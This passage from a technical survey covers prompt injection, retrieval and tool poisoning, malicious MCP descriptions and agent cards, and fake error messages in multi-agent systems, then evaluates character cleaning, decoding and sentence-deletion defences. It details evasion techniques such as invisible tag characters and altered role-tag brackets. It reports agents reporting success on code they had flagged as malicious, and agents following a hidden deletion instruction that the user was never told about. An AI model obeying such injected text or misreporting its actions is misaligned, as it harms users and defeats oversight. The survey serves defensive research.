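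Cleaning the victim's query doesn't help here, because the victim wrote an ordinary question. The operator could screen the attacker's query before storing it, but *LaCache* (2026) points out that the attacker controls every word of that query and can tune it to pass the screen. LaCache instead checks the opening of the response, which the attacker can influence only through the model.

*Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a test that deletes part of a matched entry and checks how its similarity to the new query changes. The similarity falls if the match is genuine and rises if the deleted part was malicious, just as removing the ten billing tokens in the averaging example would raise the cosine with the technical route from 0.89 to 1. A separate cache for each user would also stop one customer from planting answers for another, but fewer answers would be reused.

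### Planted documents

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system embeds the user's question, fetches the passages with the most similar embeddings and gives them to the language model as evidence. An attacker can plant hostile text in a stored document, and cleaning the question does not remove it. According to *ShieldRAG* (2026), the attack succeeds only if the system retrieves the planted passage and the passage then changes the answer.

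*PoisonedRAG* (2024) reported that planting five texts per question in a database of millions of texts succeeded 90% of the time. A large database gives little protection, because a planted text competes only with the passages closest to the question.

The attacker needs to anticipate the question. An easy way to make the planted text resemble the question is to copy the question into it, next to a false answer. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) found that this method fails on a different question about the same fact. The researchers instead had a language model write false background knowledge to plant, so that the attack would cover such questions.

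Many retrieval systems split documents into chunks and use a second model to reorder the retrieved chunks by relevance. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) found that older poisoning attacks were much weaker against such systems. One reason is that splitting can separate the part of a document that resembles the question from the part that contains the false answer. The paper also presents an attack designed for these systems, which did consistently better than the older ones.

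Newer models remain vulnerable. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) used pairs of planted documents, one of which has no effect unless the other is present. In 15 scenarios, the attack succeeded 7 times against GPT-5.3, 9 times against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 14 times against Llama 4. These samples are too small to rank the first two models. Adding keyword search to embedding search cut the rate of retrieving both documents from 38% to zero, but the attacker had designed the documents only for embedding search.

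A planted document can also do damage without containing any instructions. If a system retrieves a fixed number of passages, each planted passage it retrieves replaces a genuine one. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) measures this effect separately from whether the model follows any planted instructions.

### A tool that wins the selection

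An agent with thousands of tools can't read every description before each step, so it often selects a tool in two stages. A retriever finds the few descriptions closest to the task, and a language model reads those and picks one tool. *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) presents ToolHijacker, an attack on this two-stage selection. The attacker publishes one tool on an open platform and has no access to the agent, its retriever or the other tools.

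The attacker writes the tool's description in two parts, R for retrieval and S for selection. A language model writes R by reading five sample requests and describing a tool that would handle them all, which brings the description's embedding close to those of such requests. To make S, the attacker builds a small imitation of the agent. One language model writes variants of S, another chooses among the planted tool and four others, and the program keeps the variants that get the planted tool chosen most often.

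The researchers tested seven kinds of task, with 100 differently worded requests for each, on two collections of tools. GPT-4o chose the planted tool 96% of the time in the smaller collection, which had 199 genuine tools, and 85% of the time in the larger one, which had 9,650. In the larger collection, the retriever included the planted tool in its top five 95% of the time. Across eight models from 2023 and 2024, the lowest success rate was 70%, for Claude 3 Haiku with a gradient-based version of the attack.

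For one task, they also tested each part of the description alone on GPT-4o:

| Description | Retrieved | Chosen |
|---|---|---|
| R and S | 100% | 99% |
| R only | 100% | 5% |
| S only | 65% | 63% |

With R alone, the planted tool reached the list every time, but the model rarely chose it over the genuine tools for the same job. With S alone, the model chose the planted tool almost every time it reached the list, but it failed to reach the list a third of the time. Blunt commands, such as telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions, worked at most 32% of the time, largely because the retriever seldom retrieved a description that didn't mention the task.

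The hostile text is in the stored description, and defences that look for commands did little against it. StruQ and SecAlign, two models trained to ignore instructions inside data, still chose the planted tool between 87% and 99.7% of the time. Such training doesn't address the problem, because the model has to rely on descriptions to choose a tool, and the planted descriptions read like genuine ones. A filter for surprising text missed all 14 documents that the attacker had written in ordinary words.

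Advertising can have a similar effect. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) added one sentence to a tool's description that praised the tool and recommended using it whenever possible. GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B then used it more than seven times as often as an identical tool with the original description. A rule against hostile instructions could not easily distinguish that sentence from ordinary marketing.

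### Descriptions in Model Context Protocol servers

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools. Each MCP server supplies the names and descriptions of its tools, which the application puts into the model's input. An attacker who runs a server can use those descriptions to get their tools chosen or to give the model instructions, an attack called tool poisoning.

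*MCPSecBench* (2025) gave a malicious tool almost the same name as a harmless one, and the systems chose the malicious tool every time. In *MCPXKIT* (2025), descriptions that presented a tool as the best option succeeded in over 70% of runs, but each test had only ten runs.

*MCPTox* (2025) tested poisoned descriptions of tools from more than 45 real servers and found an average success rate of 36.5% across models. Commands borrowed from a benchmark for injected tool results worked poorly when placed in tool descriptions. An attacker has to write a description differently because it is one of many in the model's input from the start, while a tool's result is the newest text there.

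An operator can clean these descriptions when a server supplies them. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) shows that invisible characters can hide instructions from the person approving a tool while the model still receives them, so a person's approval isn't enough. Shi and colleagues note that a server can change its description after approval, so the operator would have to repeat the cleaning whenever the text changes. Rejecting every odd description is impractical. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) cites a survey of 856 tools on 103 MCP servers, in which 97.1% of the descriptions had at least one quality problem.

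Attackers have used a similar route outside the laboratory. *Under the Hood of SKILL.md* (2026) describes a skill as a package that teaches an agent a task. The skill's main file starts with a name and description, which help the agent decide when to load the skill, followed by instructions. An attacker can therefore use one file both to get the skill chosen and to direct the agent. *SKILLLITE* (2026), citing the network company Cisco, reports that attackers planted over 800 malicious skills in the ClawHub registry, about a fifth of its contents.

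### Helper agents that describe themselves

In a multi-agent system, an orchestrator divides work among helper agents. Under the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol, it chooses helpers by reading their "agent cards", which advertise their skills. As in the previous attacks, the hostile text is in a stored item, here the agent card. *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026) found that an agent's name and description could sway the orchestrator's choice. *We Have All the Cards* (2026) distinguishes cards that exaggerate an agent's abilities from cards that contain instructions to the orchestrator.

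Alsheich and colleagues measured the second kind. They put one malicious agent among four useful ones and gave it a description containing instructions to the router. The agent failed at every task, so a good router would not choose it. An AutoGen router that uses a language model to read the descriptions chose it for 75% of general-knowledge questions and 67% of harder reasoning questions. EmbedLLM, which compares embeddings, chose it for 6% and 1%, respectively.

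The researchers' own router, ANTAP, chose the malicious agent at most 0.4% of the time. When an agent joins, ANTAP tests it on 1,000 trusted questions to learn which kinds it answers well. For each new query, ANTAP scores the agents by multiplying the query's embedding by numbers learned from these tests, then picks the agent with the highest score, so the agents' descriptions don't affect the choice. The malicious agent was easy to exclude in this test because the researchers had marked it as failing every trusted question. An agent that behaves well during testing and badly later would be harder to exclude. ANTAP's choice also depends on the query, and it sent 55% of harmful requests without a trigger, and up to 63% of those with one, to agents that complied.

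### Misdirected hand-offs

An orchestrator also decides what to do next from the reports its helpers send back. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, exploited this with fake error messages:

1. A user asks the system to show what is in a file, such as a saved email attachment.
2. The orchestrator passes the job to an agent that reads files.
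3. The file's text imitates an error message, which claims that the file has to be run before anyone can view it. The agent reports this error.
4. The orchestrator takes the report for a real obstacle and asks another agent to run the file.
5. The program inside gives the attacker control of the computer.

The user's request is benign, but the file it involves contains hostile text. When that text reaches the orchestrator, it looks like a status report from a trusted helper agent.

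The researchers tested three frameworks, AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT, with two GPT-4o models and two Gemini 1.5 models. In the main test, a web page led the system to download the file. They used three styles of error message and two wordings of the request, and ran each combination ten times. They report average success rates of 45% to 64%, depending on the framework and how it assigns work. However, simple averages of their figures for individual models range from 49% to 77%. Three older injection templates worked at most 1% of the time.

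GPT-4o never ran the malicious program when a user openly asked it to, but the fake errors made systems built on GPT-4o run it 58% to 90% of the time. In some Crew AI runs, the coding agent recognised the code as malicious and wrote warnings into it, but reported success to the orchestrator, which then had the code run. The attack also worked on an AutoGen setup in which agents take turns in a fixed order, so it doesn't depend on an orchestrator choosing the wrong helper. Even without that choice, agents may act on earlier reports they can see.

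Triedman and colleagues consider this attack different from indirect prompt injection, though under the broad definition it is a form of indirect injection. A fake error looks like a step towards finishing the task, whereas the old templates interrupt the task with a new demand. The injections that worked on GPT-5 in Hofer and colleagues' tests also looked like steps towards finishing the task.

The models in that study date from 2024, but *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) found related failures in newer systems. It tested the coding products Claude Code and Codex. In Claude Code, a strong model, Opus 5, handed work to a weaker one, Haiku 4.5. The researchers compared each model reading the hostile material alone with the strong model delegating to the weak one or to an equally strong one. Some attacks failed against the strong model alone but succeeded once it delegated the reading.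 Giving the reading to a cheaper model to save money can therefore remove the protection that the expensive model would have provided.

*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tested several ways to inject prompts into a system of six agents. Injections passed in messages between agents succeeded 31% of the time, and those that spread through the orchestrator succeeded 28%, compared with 16% for a user's direct attempts to replace the orchestrator's task.

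Asking a second helper agent to check the first doesn't necessarily help. In one run described in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026), a user wanted a summary of a web page that contained a hidden instruction to delete a file. The first helper deleted the file and returned the summary. The second, assigned to verify the work, read the same page, confirmed the summary and followed the same instruction. The orchestrator accepted both reports and gave the user the summary without mentioning the deletion.

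An attacker can also stop agents from finishing a task. In *From Monoliths to Swarms* (2026), one hostile website got a Crew AI agent to reveal its role, and a second used that information to make two agents delegate the same task to each other until the run crashed. The researchers assumed that the hostile text was already on the pages. This attack can't work on a single agent because it has no other agent to delegate to.

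## Cleaning characters and encodings before embedding

An operator can start by cleaning the characters in the text that a router or agent receives. Unicode includes look-alike and invisible characters, so a hostile sentence can look ordinary to a person while a tokeniser splits it into unfamiliar pieces. Character cleaning tries to undo this and takes little time. In *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026), a benchmark of injections hidden in web posts, Unicode normalisation added less than 0.5% to the running time of a document-retrieval system.

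### How odd characters change a score

A tokeniser splits text using a fixed vocabulary, which usually has a single entry for a common word such as "Monday". If someone puts a zero-width space in the middle of the word, the tokeniser splits it into smaller pieces, such as "Mon", the invisible character and "day". Replacing the Latin "o" in "slot" with the identical-looking Cyrillic letter has a similar effect. An embedding model or classifier has learned much less about the pieces than about the whole word. If a one-token word in a six-token query breaks into four pieces, the query grows to nine tokens and the word's share of a mean-pooled embedding rises from 17% to 44%.

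Large language models handle this better. *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (2025) put invisible control characters between the visible ones and found that models could tolerate the resulting fragments. A large model may therefore understand text that the small classifier in front of it no longer recognises. *Broken-Token* (2025) counts characters per token to detect the fragments and treats them as a warning sign.

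Routers are sensitive even to random typos. In *Routing Without Embeddings*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered up to 30% of the letters in queries by doubling, deleting, swapping or mistyping them. At 30%, routing accuracy, which measures how well the chosen models answer, fell by about 1 to 2.3 percentage points. Routing had only a small advantage over always using the best single model, which scored 73.5%. A router built on embeddings from the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B fell from 76.3% to 74.1%, losing about four-fifths of that advantage.

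Routers look worse when changed decisions are counted, because several models can often answer the same question and a changed choice need not change the result. Huot, Kaisers and Lapata (2026), in *When is Routing Meaningful?*, measured how often a router picked the same model after a small alteration to the query. With eleven models to choose from, a router made by prompting a language model repeated its choice only about 60% of the time, and typos changed its choice about as often as complete rewrites did. In tests with artificial specialist models, routers that looked up the nearest stored examples chose well on the original queries but almost at random on the altered ones.

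### A five-step routine

Metere (2026), in *enclawed*, describes a hardened version of the personal assistant OpenClaw. It cleans text from chat channels, retrieved documents and tools before adding it to a prompt:

1. Replace control characters, except tabs, with the Unicode replacement character, a visible symbol that stands for unreadable text.
2. Delete the characters that change the direction in which text runs.
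3. Delete five zero-width characters.
4. Put a visible label in front of any line that starts with a role name and a colon, so that the model treats the line as quoted content.
5. Insert a zero-width character before any line of three backticks, which opens or closes a block of code. Hostile text then can't close a block that the application has wrapped around it.

Suppose an office worker pastes a harmless message from a chat: "Is the ２ pm slot free on Monday?" The 2 is a full-width character from an East Asian keyboard, the "o" in "slot" is Cyrillic, and "Monday" contains a zero-width space. Two invisible tag characters follow the question mark. A second line starts with "User:" and ends with "SGVsbG8=", which is "Hello" in Base64. The table compares the five steps with NFKC, the Unicode normalisation form that operators most often use for this purpose.

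| Part of the message | The five steps | NFKC | What else would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-width 2 | No change | Becomes an ordinary 2 | A look-alike table |
| Cyrillic "o" in "slot" | No change | No change | A look-alike table |
| Zero-width space in "Monday" | Disappears | No change | Deleting all format characters |
| Tag characters | No change | No change | Deleting tag characters |
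| Line starting with "User" | Gets a label, if the line break survives | No change | Deleting role names |
| Base64 greeting | No change | No change | Decoding |

Step 1 may remove the line break, because line breaks are control characters and Metere's description exempts only tabs. If the program follows that description exactly, the message becomes a single line, and step 4 no longer finds "User" at the start of a line. The code may keep line breaks, though.

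The order of the steps also matters, because step 5 adds zero-width characters, which step 3 deletes. If a later component deletes them too, it removes the protection around code blocks. Metere presents the routine as a defence against common tricks, not a complete solution to prompt injection.

### Normalisation and look-alike letters

NFKC replaces a character with the plainer equivalent that the Unicode standard lists for it. For example, the single character "ﬁ" becomes an "f" and an "i". NFKC doesn't convert the Cyrillic "о" to the Latin "o", because Unicode treats them as separate letters that look alike, and it doesn't delete zero-width spaces, although people often expect it to do both. *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* gives NFKC as an example of normalisation that removes zero-width characters and common look-alikes, but removing them requires additional steps.

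*Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) found that look-alike letters fooled a detector of machine-written text 41% of the time, both before and after NFKC normalization.

Replacing look-alike characters requires a table that pairs each one with the letter it imitates. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) used a table of 47 pairs, deleted zero-width characters and then applied NFKC. These steps exactly restored 97% of the documents with added zero-width characters. One detector misclassified 98.5% of human-written texts when they contained added zero-width characters, and cleaning reduced that to 1.0%. Detection of texts with look-alikes returned to between 86% and 104% of its normal level. When an attack also swapped words, recovery ranged from 16% to 91%, because replacing characters can't restore the original words.

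Operators who train their own classifier must also decide whether to clean the training examples. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), which describes another detector of machine-written text, found that cleaning was effective when applied to the text being checked. Cleaning the training texts too removed disguised examples that the detector could have learned from, so the final version trains on raw text and cleans only the text it checks.

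### Invisible instructions

Invisible characters can break up words, but they can also carry a whole message. The 128 characters in Unicode's tag block correspond to the basic keyboard characters, so an entire sentence can be written invisibly. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) tested whether models follow such hidden instructions. With tools available, Anthropic's Sonnet complied 47.4% of the time, Opus 30.1% and Haiku 25.0%, compared with 10.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 0.9% for GPT-4o-mini. Tools mattered because a model could write a short program to decode the message.

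The highest rates, from 69% to 100%, required a hint in the prompt about how to decode the hidden text. An attacker who controls only a web page could include such a hint, but then part of the attack would be visible.

The same study recommends deleting tag characters and suspicious runs of zero-width characters before the text reaches the model. It advises against deleting whole Unicode categories, because emoji use some of the same characters. The five-step routine would disrupt a message written in zero-width characters but leave one written in tag characters intact.

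### Decoding Base64 and similar formats

Base64 represents data with letters, digits and a few symbols. URL encoding replaces a character with a percent sign and a code, such as %20 for a space. Normalisation does not affect either, because the encoded text is already made up of ordinary characters.

*Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) reports that one scanner for payment agents caught look-alike characters, zero-width characters, full-width letters and HTML codes. The scanner missed Base64 and URL encoding, and it caught only some identifiers that an attacker had split across several fields. The researchers didn't test text encoded more than once. They recommend decoding text repeatedly until it stops changing, and scanning it after every round.

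*A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) combines decoding with Unicode folding, then looks for known attack phrases. Decoded text can contain look-alike and zero-width characters, so an operator should repeat the character cleaning after each round of decoding.

Decoding also requires guessing which text is encoded. The word "test" is valid Base64 for three bytes of gibberish. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) pairs hostile requests with harmless ones that use the same formats. One harmless user asks why URLs encode a space as %20, and automatic decoding would replace the %20 in the question with a space. Another asks about order A7B3D. A cleaner that turns digits back into the letters they resemble, to undo spellings such as "l33t", could change the order number.

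Decoding only the copy that a detector reads is safer than also giving the model the decoded version, which would put into plain words an instruction that the model might not have decoded itself. An operator can also leave the text unchanged and ask a person for approval. *ClawGuard* (2026), a security layer for agents, scores how heavily shell commands are disguised and asks the user to approve the more suspicious ones.

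Decoding the input doesn't stop a model from encoding its output. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) analyses attacks from a 2024 competition and concludes that normalisation neutralises three of four classes, including requests written as character codes. But in the paper's example of that class, GPT-3.5 revealed a secret by writing it as character codes, which only a check on the reply would have caught.

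### Fake role markers

Some injections imitate role tags, and a program can search for these imitations using a list of known patterns. This works only if attackers use patterns on the list.

Crawford and McClure (2026), in *Investigating Detection and Obfuscation of Prompt Injection Attacks*, tested this on agents that examine compiled software. They made 20 programs containing fake role tags and searched for text in angle brackets, which rarely occurs in the code that such agents read. When they changed the angle brackets to square brackets, the search found none of the 20 attacks.

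The new brackets also made the attacks weaker. All the original versions worked on Qwen3-8B, but only eight did after the change. On an open model with 120 billion parameters, the number that worked fell from 13 to 10. A real role tag is often a single token that appeared throughout the model's training, whereas an imitation in other brackets is a string of ordinary tokens that the model has to interpret. The search therefore gave some protection by forcing the attacker to use a less effective imitation.

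The routine in enclawed recognises only five role names, each followed by a colon. It also labels lines in harmless text, such as a pasted interview or chat log. Ye and colleagues' experiments suggest that even recognising every role marker would not be enough, because a model can mistake unmarked text for a user's message based on its style.

Yeo and Choi (2025), in *Multimodal Prompt Injection Attacks*, deleted role names and well-known attack phrases from a web page before giving it to eight models, and four still followed the injected instructions. This is weak evidence because they had to reconstruct some results from incomplete logs and ran no comparison without the filter.

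### Detectors with and without cleaning

Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025) tested twelve ways of altering characters on six detectors of prompt injection and jailbreaking, including Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield and Meta's Prompt Guard. Some attacks evaded a detector every time. The researchers didn't repeat the tests with normalisation, so their results don't show how much accuracy it would have restored.

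*Baszta* (2026) does make that comparison, though for a Polish classifier of harmful content. Six kinds of disguise changed 8.7% of the classifier's decisions on average. The figure fell to 3.0% after the researchers added a cleaner that undid look-alike characters, odd spacing, repeated letters and digits used as letters. Look-alikes no longer changed any decisions. The test favoured the cleaner, because the same researchers wrote both it and the disguises.

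Cleaners do worse against attacks their designers didn't anticipate. *Antares-Smaug* (2026) tested two cleaners that converted characters and deleted sentences matching lists of attack phrases. In one set of results, they cut the success rate of attacks used to design the first cleaner from 48.4% to 8.9% and 15.4%. For disguised injections not used in its design, they cut the rate from 29.0% to 17.1% and 21.3%. In another set of results, one cleaner had no effect on the disguised injections.

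An attacker can also confuse a tokeniser using only ordinary letters, which normalisation doesn't change. *TokenBreak* (2025) alters words slightly so that a classifier's tokeniser splits them in the wrong places, while the model behind the classifier still interprets them correctly. The attack never succeeded on classifiers with a Unigram tokeniser, which chooses the most probable way to split a string.

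Unigram tokenisers have a weakness of their own. In *Tokenization Confusion*, Chester (2025) examined Prompt Guard 2, the successor to a detector that Hackett and colleagues had tested. Its tokeniser already applies NFKC, but it also removes spaces, so "now here" and "nowhere" become the same string. Chester found that placing certain ordinary words next to a telltale word made the tokeniser join the end of one to the start of the other, so the telltale word no longer appeared among the detector's tokens. Qwen 2.5, whose tokeniser preserves word boundaries, still interpreted the instruction correctly.

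Chester tried only a few handmade prompts and gives no success rate, but one working example is enough to show that NFKC doesn't prevent this kind of evasion.

### When the checked text is not the received text

In Chester's test, Prompt Guard 2 and Qwen received the same characters but processed different tokens. The difference can be much greater if an operator cleans only one copy of the text.

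Cleaning can make a system less safe if the detector checks the cleaned text but the agent receives the original. For example, if a web page contains an instruction in Unicode tag characters, the cleaner deletes them, so the detector finds nothing wrong, and the agent then receives the page with the instruction still in it.

Crawford and McClure demonstrated a similar mismatch. Their detector checked a list of the readable strings in each program, while the agent read a reconstruction of the program's code. By adding a non-printing character, they kept the hostile text off the list, but it still appeared in the code the agent read. The attack succeeded on 18 of the 20 programs.

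| The detector reads | The model receives | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Raw text | Raw text | Both get the same characters, but a disguise may fool the detector |
| Cleaned text | Raw text | The detector isn't fooled by the disguise, but the model may receive text that nobody checked |
| Cleaned text | Cleaned text | The model receives what the detector checked, including any damage to harmless text |
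| Both versions | Cleaned text, or raw text after approval | The operator can see what cleaning removed, but has to decide which differences are harmless |

*Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends comparing the input before and after cleaning. The system raises an alert if cleaning has removed control or invisible characters, keeps a record of them, and asks for approval if they appear near code or a database query. The paper also recommends testing whether the detector's tokeniser and the model's tokeniser treat unusual characters the same way.

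A router needs less caution than a detector, because its job isn't to determine whether the text is safe. However, cleaning also changes the scores of harmless queries. Lu and colleagues' own router counts Cyrillic words, accented letters and curly quotation marks, so converting these would change its inputs. An operator who adds a cleaning step should recalibrate the threshold on cleaned traffic.

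#### What cleaning does to legitimate text

Cleaning the model's copy closes the gap but can change what the user meant. NFKC turns 2⁵, which equals 32, into 25, and turns 1½ into 11⁄2, which reads as eleven halves. These errors are serious because the result is still a plausible number, and nothing in the cleaned text shows the model that anything is missing.

Merging repeated spaces destroys the indentation that gives a Python program its structure. A programmer who asks why a file won't run may have pasted in the invisible character that causes the fault, and cleaning would delete it before the model could find it.

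Cleaning causes more problems for people who write in non-Latin scripts. The Russian word "сор", meaning litter, is made up entirely of letters that look Latin, so a table that replaces look-alikes with Latin letters would turn it into "cop". The first cleaner in *Antares-Smaug* avoids this by converting Cyrillic letters only inside words that also contain Latin ones. An attacker can get past that rule by writing a whole word in Cyrillic look-alikes, if every letter in it has one.

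Persian uses a zero-width character inside many words, and some emoji use another to join several pictures into one. The five-step routine deletes both. The flag emoji for England, Scotland and Wales need tag characters and become plain black flags without them. The cleaning steps in *DeBERTa-ConPara* also remove accents, which turns "résumé" into "resume", and could remove some vowel signs from Hindi.

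In *Hidden-in-Plain-Text*, normalising text and removing hidden web-page content reduced the share of questions that a document-retrieval system could answer by about two percentage points on average. The loss could be much larger for people who write in Persian or ask about mathematics.

### Attacks in ordinary characters

Character cleaning does not alter hostile instructions written in ordinary English, forged reasoning, fake error messages or planted documents containing false facts.

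Misspellings survive too, since NFKC cannot determine which letters the writer intended. *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a study of robots that follow written commands, found that the strongest preprocessing defence was to replace each request with the closest match from a fixed list of approved commands. That restricts what people can ask for, and an altered request can still match the wrong command. A router in front of a general-purpose assistant can't use this defence because it has no fixed list of commands.

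No published study appears to have tested character cleaning against router triggers. For triggers made of ordinary tokens, the result follows without an experiment. If N is the cleaning program, S the router's score, c the trigger and x the query, the router computes S(N(c‖x)). When the trigger and the query are already in standard form, N changes nothing, so:

S(N(c‖x)) = S(c‖x)

The upgrade rate therefore stays the same. An experiment would be informative for the scrambled triggers that Shafran and colleagues found, because cleaning might alter some of their characters and weaken them. But an attacker who knew about the cleaning could run N on every candidate during the search and discard any that changed. Each round tries enough tokens that losing a few would hardly slow the search. The mathematics and programming keywords that Kassem and colleagues added to queries need no search, and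 a character cleaner would leave them all unchanged.

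## Rewriting the query or cutting out suspect passages

Character cleaning does not remove hostile instructions written in ordinary words. Rewriting the text or cutting out passages can remove them, but it can also change the meaning of the user's query or the document.

### Paraphrasing and random changes

Both forms of rewriting became known in 2023 as defences against the scrambled suffixes that make language models answer harmful requests. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues had a second language model paraphrase each prompt before the main model read it. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, runs the model on all of them and returns an answer that agrees with the majority.

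Tuned strings are fragile because the search chose each token for its effect in combination with the others. If a program changes each character with 10% probability, a 50-character string has a 0.9^50 chance of surviving intact, or about 0.5%. A paraphrasing model will usually drop such a string because it has no meaning to restate.

A good paraphrase keeps the meaning of a clearly written instruction. Adding random typos doesn't remove it either, since a large model can still understand a sentence with a tenth of its letters wrong. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (Datta, Umble and colleagues, 2026) tested paraphrasing on short documents with an injected instruction to print a certain word. Across four styles of injection, paraphrasing cut the success rate against Llama 3 8B from 66–87% to 31–42%. But in 82.7% of cases the paraphrasing model carried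 out the injected task itself, so the main model received the result in place of the instruction. Some of the improvement therefore came from the attack succeeding one step earlier, which is harmless only if the paraphrasing model has no access to tools or secrets. *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Zhong, Miao and colleagues, 2025) found paraphrasing less effective against more advanced injections.

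Router triggers are tuned strings, so paraphrasing should work better on them. Shafran and colleagues raised two objections to it. Paraphrasing needs an extra language model call for every query, and the chosen model may answer the rewritten query less well because models are sensitive to wording. They did not measure either drawback or how many triggers paraphrasing would stop.

At the prices from Elbakoury and colleagues, the first cost is $0.20 per million input tokens for the smallest model to read every query, plus a charge for the text it writes. The reading alone is 8% of the bill for an operator who splits traffic evenly and 29% for one who sends a tenth of it to the strong model. An operator can avoid the second cost by giving the paraphrase only to the router and the original query to the chosen model.

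Randomly changing the query avoids the extra call, because a small router can score several altered copies with little compute. However, a damaged trigger is still odd text, and in Shafran and colleagues' tests even untuned random tokens moved many queries to the strong model. Damaging a trigger, unlike deleting it, could therefore leave much of its effect.

Readable openings, such as those Lin and colleagues extracted from high-scoring queries, look like part of the request, so a paraphrasing model is unlikely to drop them. Rewording them could still change their effect on the score, since the BERT classifier gave very different results for two sentences with the same meaning.

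### What rewording does to honest queries

Rewriting also changes the router's input when nobody is attacking. *RouterArena* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a platform for comparing routers, defines a router's robustness as the share of queries for which it picks the same model after a change of wording. The changes include paraphrases, different grammar, synonyms and typos.

In *Routing Without Embeddings*, Lu and colleagues made the same four kinds of change and measured how well the newly chosen models answered. They used a language model to produce the rewrites, instructing it to keep every fact and answer option. Always using the best single model scored 73.5%. The last column shows how much of a router's advantage over that baseline disappeared when the router was given paraphrases.

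| What the router computes from the query | Original wording | Misspelled | Paraphrased | Advantage lost to paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 counts of surface patterns | 76.4% | 76.4% | 74.9% | 52% |
| Embedding from Qwen2.5-0.5B | 76.3% | 75.8% | 75.2% | 41% |
| Embedding from ModernBERT-large | 75.9% | 74.8% | 74.8% | 46% |
| Embedding from MPNet | 75.0% | 74.8% | 74.6% | 23% |

The researchers kept each model's score for the original question, so these figures describe a system in which only the router reads the paraphrase. Even with the models answering the original question, three of the four routers lost between two-fifths and half of the benefit of routing. The routers had been trained on original wording, and training them on paraphrases might recover some of the loss. Random changes were no less harmful. When a program altered 10% of the letters, the Qwen router fell to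 74.9%, losing about half its advantage.

MPNet was trained to give sentences with similar meanings similar embeddings, which may be why paraphrasing affected its embeddings least. They were also among the least useful for routing.

A router's consistency also depends on which models it chooses from. With eleven models, the prompted router that Huot and colleagues tested repeated its choice only about 60% of the time. With a smaller group, selected to differ as much as possible in what they answered correctly, it repeated its choice for 66% of paraphrased queries and 74% of queries with synonyms swapped in.

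### Deleting sentences that conflict with the task

Datta and colleagues' own method, SONAR, takes an instruction the operator trusts, such as the user's request, and a document the operator doesn't trust. It uses a natural language inference model, a small classifier that estimates the probability that one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. SONAR subtracts the probability of contradiction from the probability of implication to get an alignment score between −1 and 1.

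Suppose that the office worker asks for a summary of the complaints about a removal firm. A sentence about a late van neither follows from the request nor contradicts it, so it scores close to 0. A sentence that tells the reader to abandon the summary contradicts the request and might score −0.8. SONAR uses such scores in five steps:

1. Split the document into sentences. For each one, compute its alignment with the request, a, and the probability that it contradicts the request, c.
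2. Add up how unusual the two values are for this document: suspicion = z(c) + z(−a), where z is the number of standard deviations above the document's average.
3. Mark every sentence whose suspicion is at least 1.5 standard deviations above average. If there is none, mark the most suspicious sentence anyway. Also mark any sentence that the classifier judges to be a command.
4. Add nearby sentences that fit the request unusually badly or are closely tied in meaning to a marked one.
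5. Delete all of these and join up the rest. If nothing would remain, keep the least suspicious sentence.

Step 4 matters because an attack usually runs over several sentences. Deleting only the sentences marked in step 3 let injections that told the model to disregard its task succeed 25% of the time, compared with 1.4% for the full method.

On the short documents, injections succeeded 33% to 98% of the time against five undefended models and at most 2.4% with SONAR. The next table gives results for BIPIA, a benchmark that places injections anywhere in longer material.

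| Material | No defence | Paraphrasing | SONAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 32.5% | 16.5% | 2.0% |
| Code | 83.0% | 53.1% | 15.0% |
| Passages for answering questions | 26.5% | 11.5% | 2.0% |
| Texts to be summarised | 32.0% | 13.0% | 0.0% |

These are attack success rates. SONAR did worst on code, which doesn't divide naturally into sentences. Paraphrasing let more attacks through than SONAR, but on emails the model scored higher on the user's task with paraphrasing (73%) than with SONAR (67%).

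Because of step 3, SONAR cuts something from almost every clean document. On the short documents, this lowered the score for the user's task by about four percentage points. The 1.5 threshold can hardly have mattered there, because no sentence in a document of three sentences or fewer can reach it, and the clean documents averaged 2.2 sentences. The largest of n numbers can be at most √(n − 1) standard deviations above their average, which is 1.41 for three numbers. SONAR must therefore usually have deleted the most suspicious sentence by default. This may also partly explain why changing the thresholds made no difference to the results. Datta and colleagues attribute that to a wide gap between hostile and harmless scores.

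A loss of four points is small for a method that removes one sentence out of two or three, so many of the test tasks can't have depended on every sentence. Other tasks would need them all. For example, if an email lists quotes from three removal companies in three sentences, SONAR deletes at least one, which could be the cheapest.

The researchers also tried attacks designed for SONAR. A suffix tuned to lower c raised the success rate to at most 1.9%, but it wasn't tuned against a or the check for commands, so the result doesn't cover an attacker who targets all three. Alternating fragments of the attack with harmless sentences succeeded at most 1% of the time, but it reduced the score for the user's task to between 67% and 69%, so an attacker who only wants to spoil the answer could still benefit.

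### Deleting what a model would obey

Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PISanitizer*, look for injected text by encouraging a model to follow it. Their method relies on attention, the mechanism by which a language model gives each earlier token a weight when it computes the next one. Tokens that strongly influence the output tend to get high weights. The input is the document alone, without the user's request:

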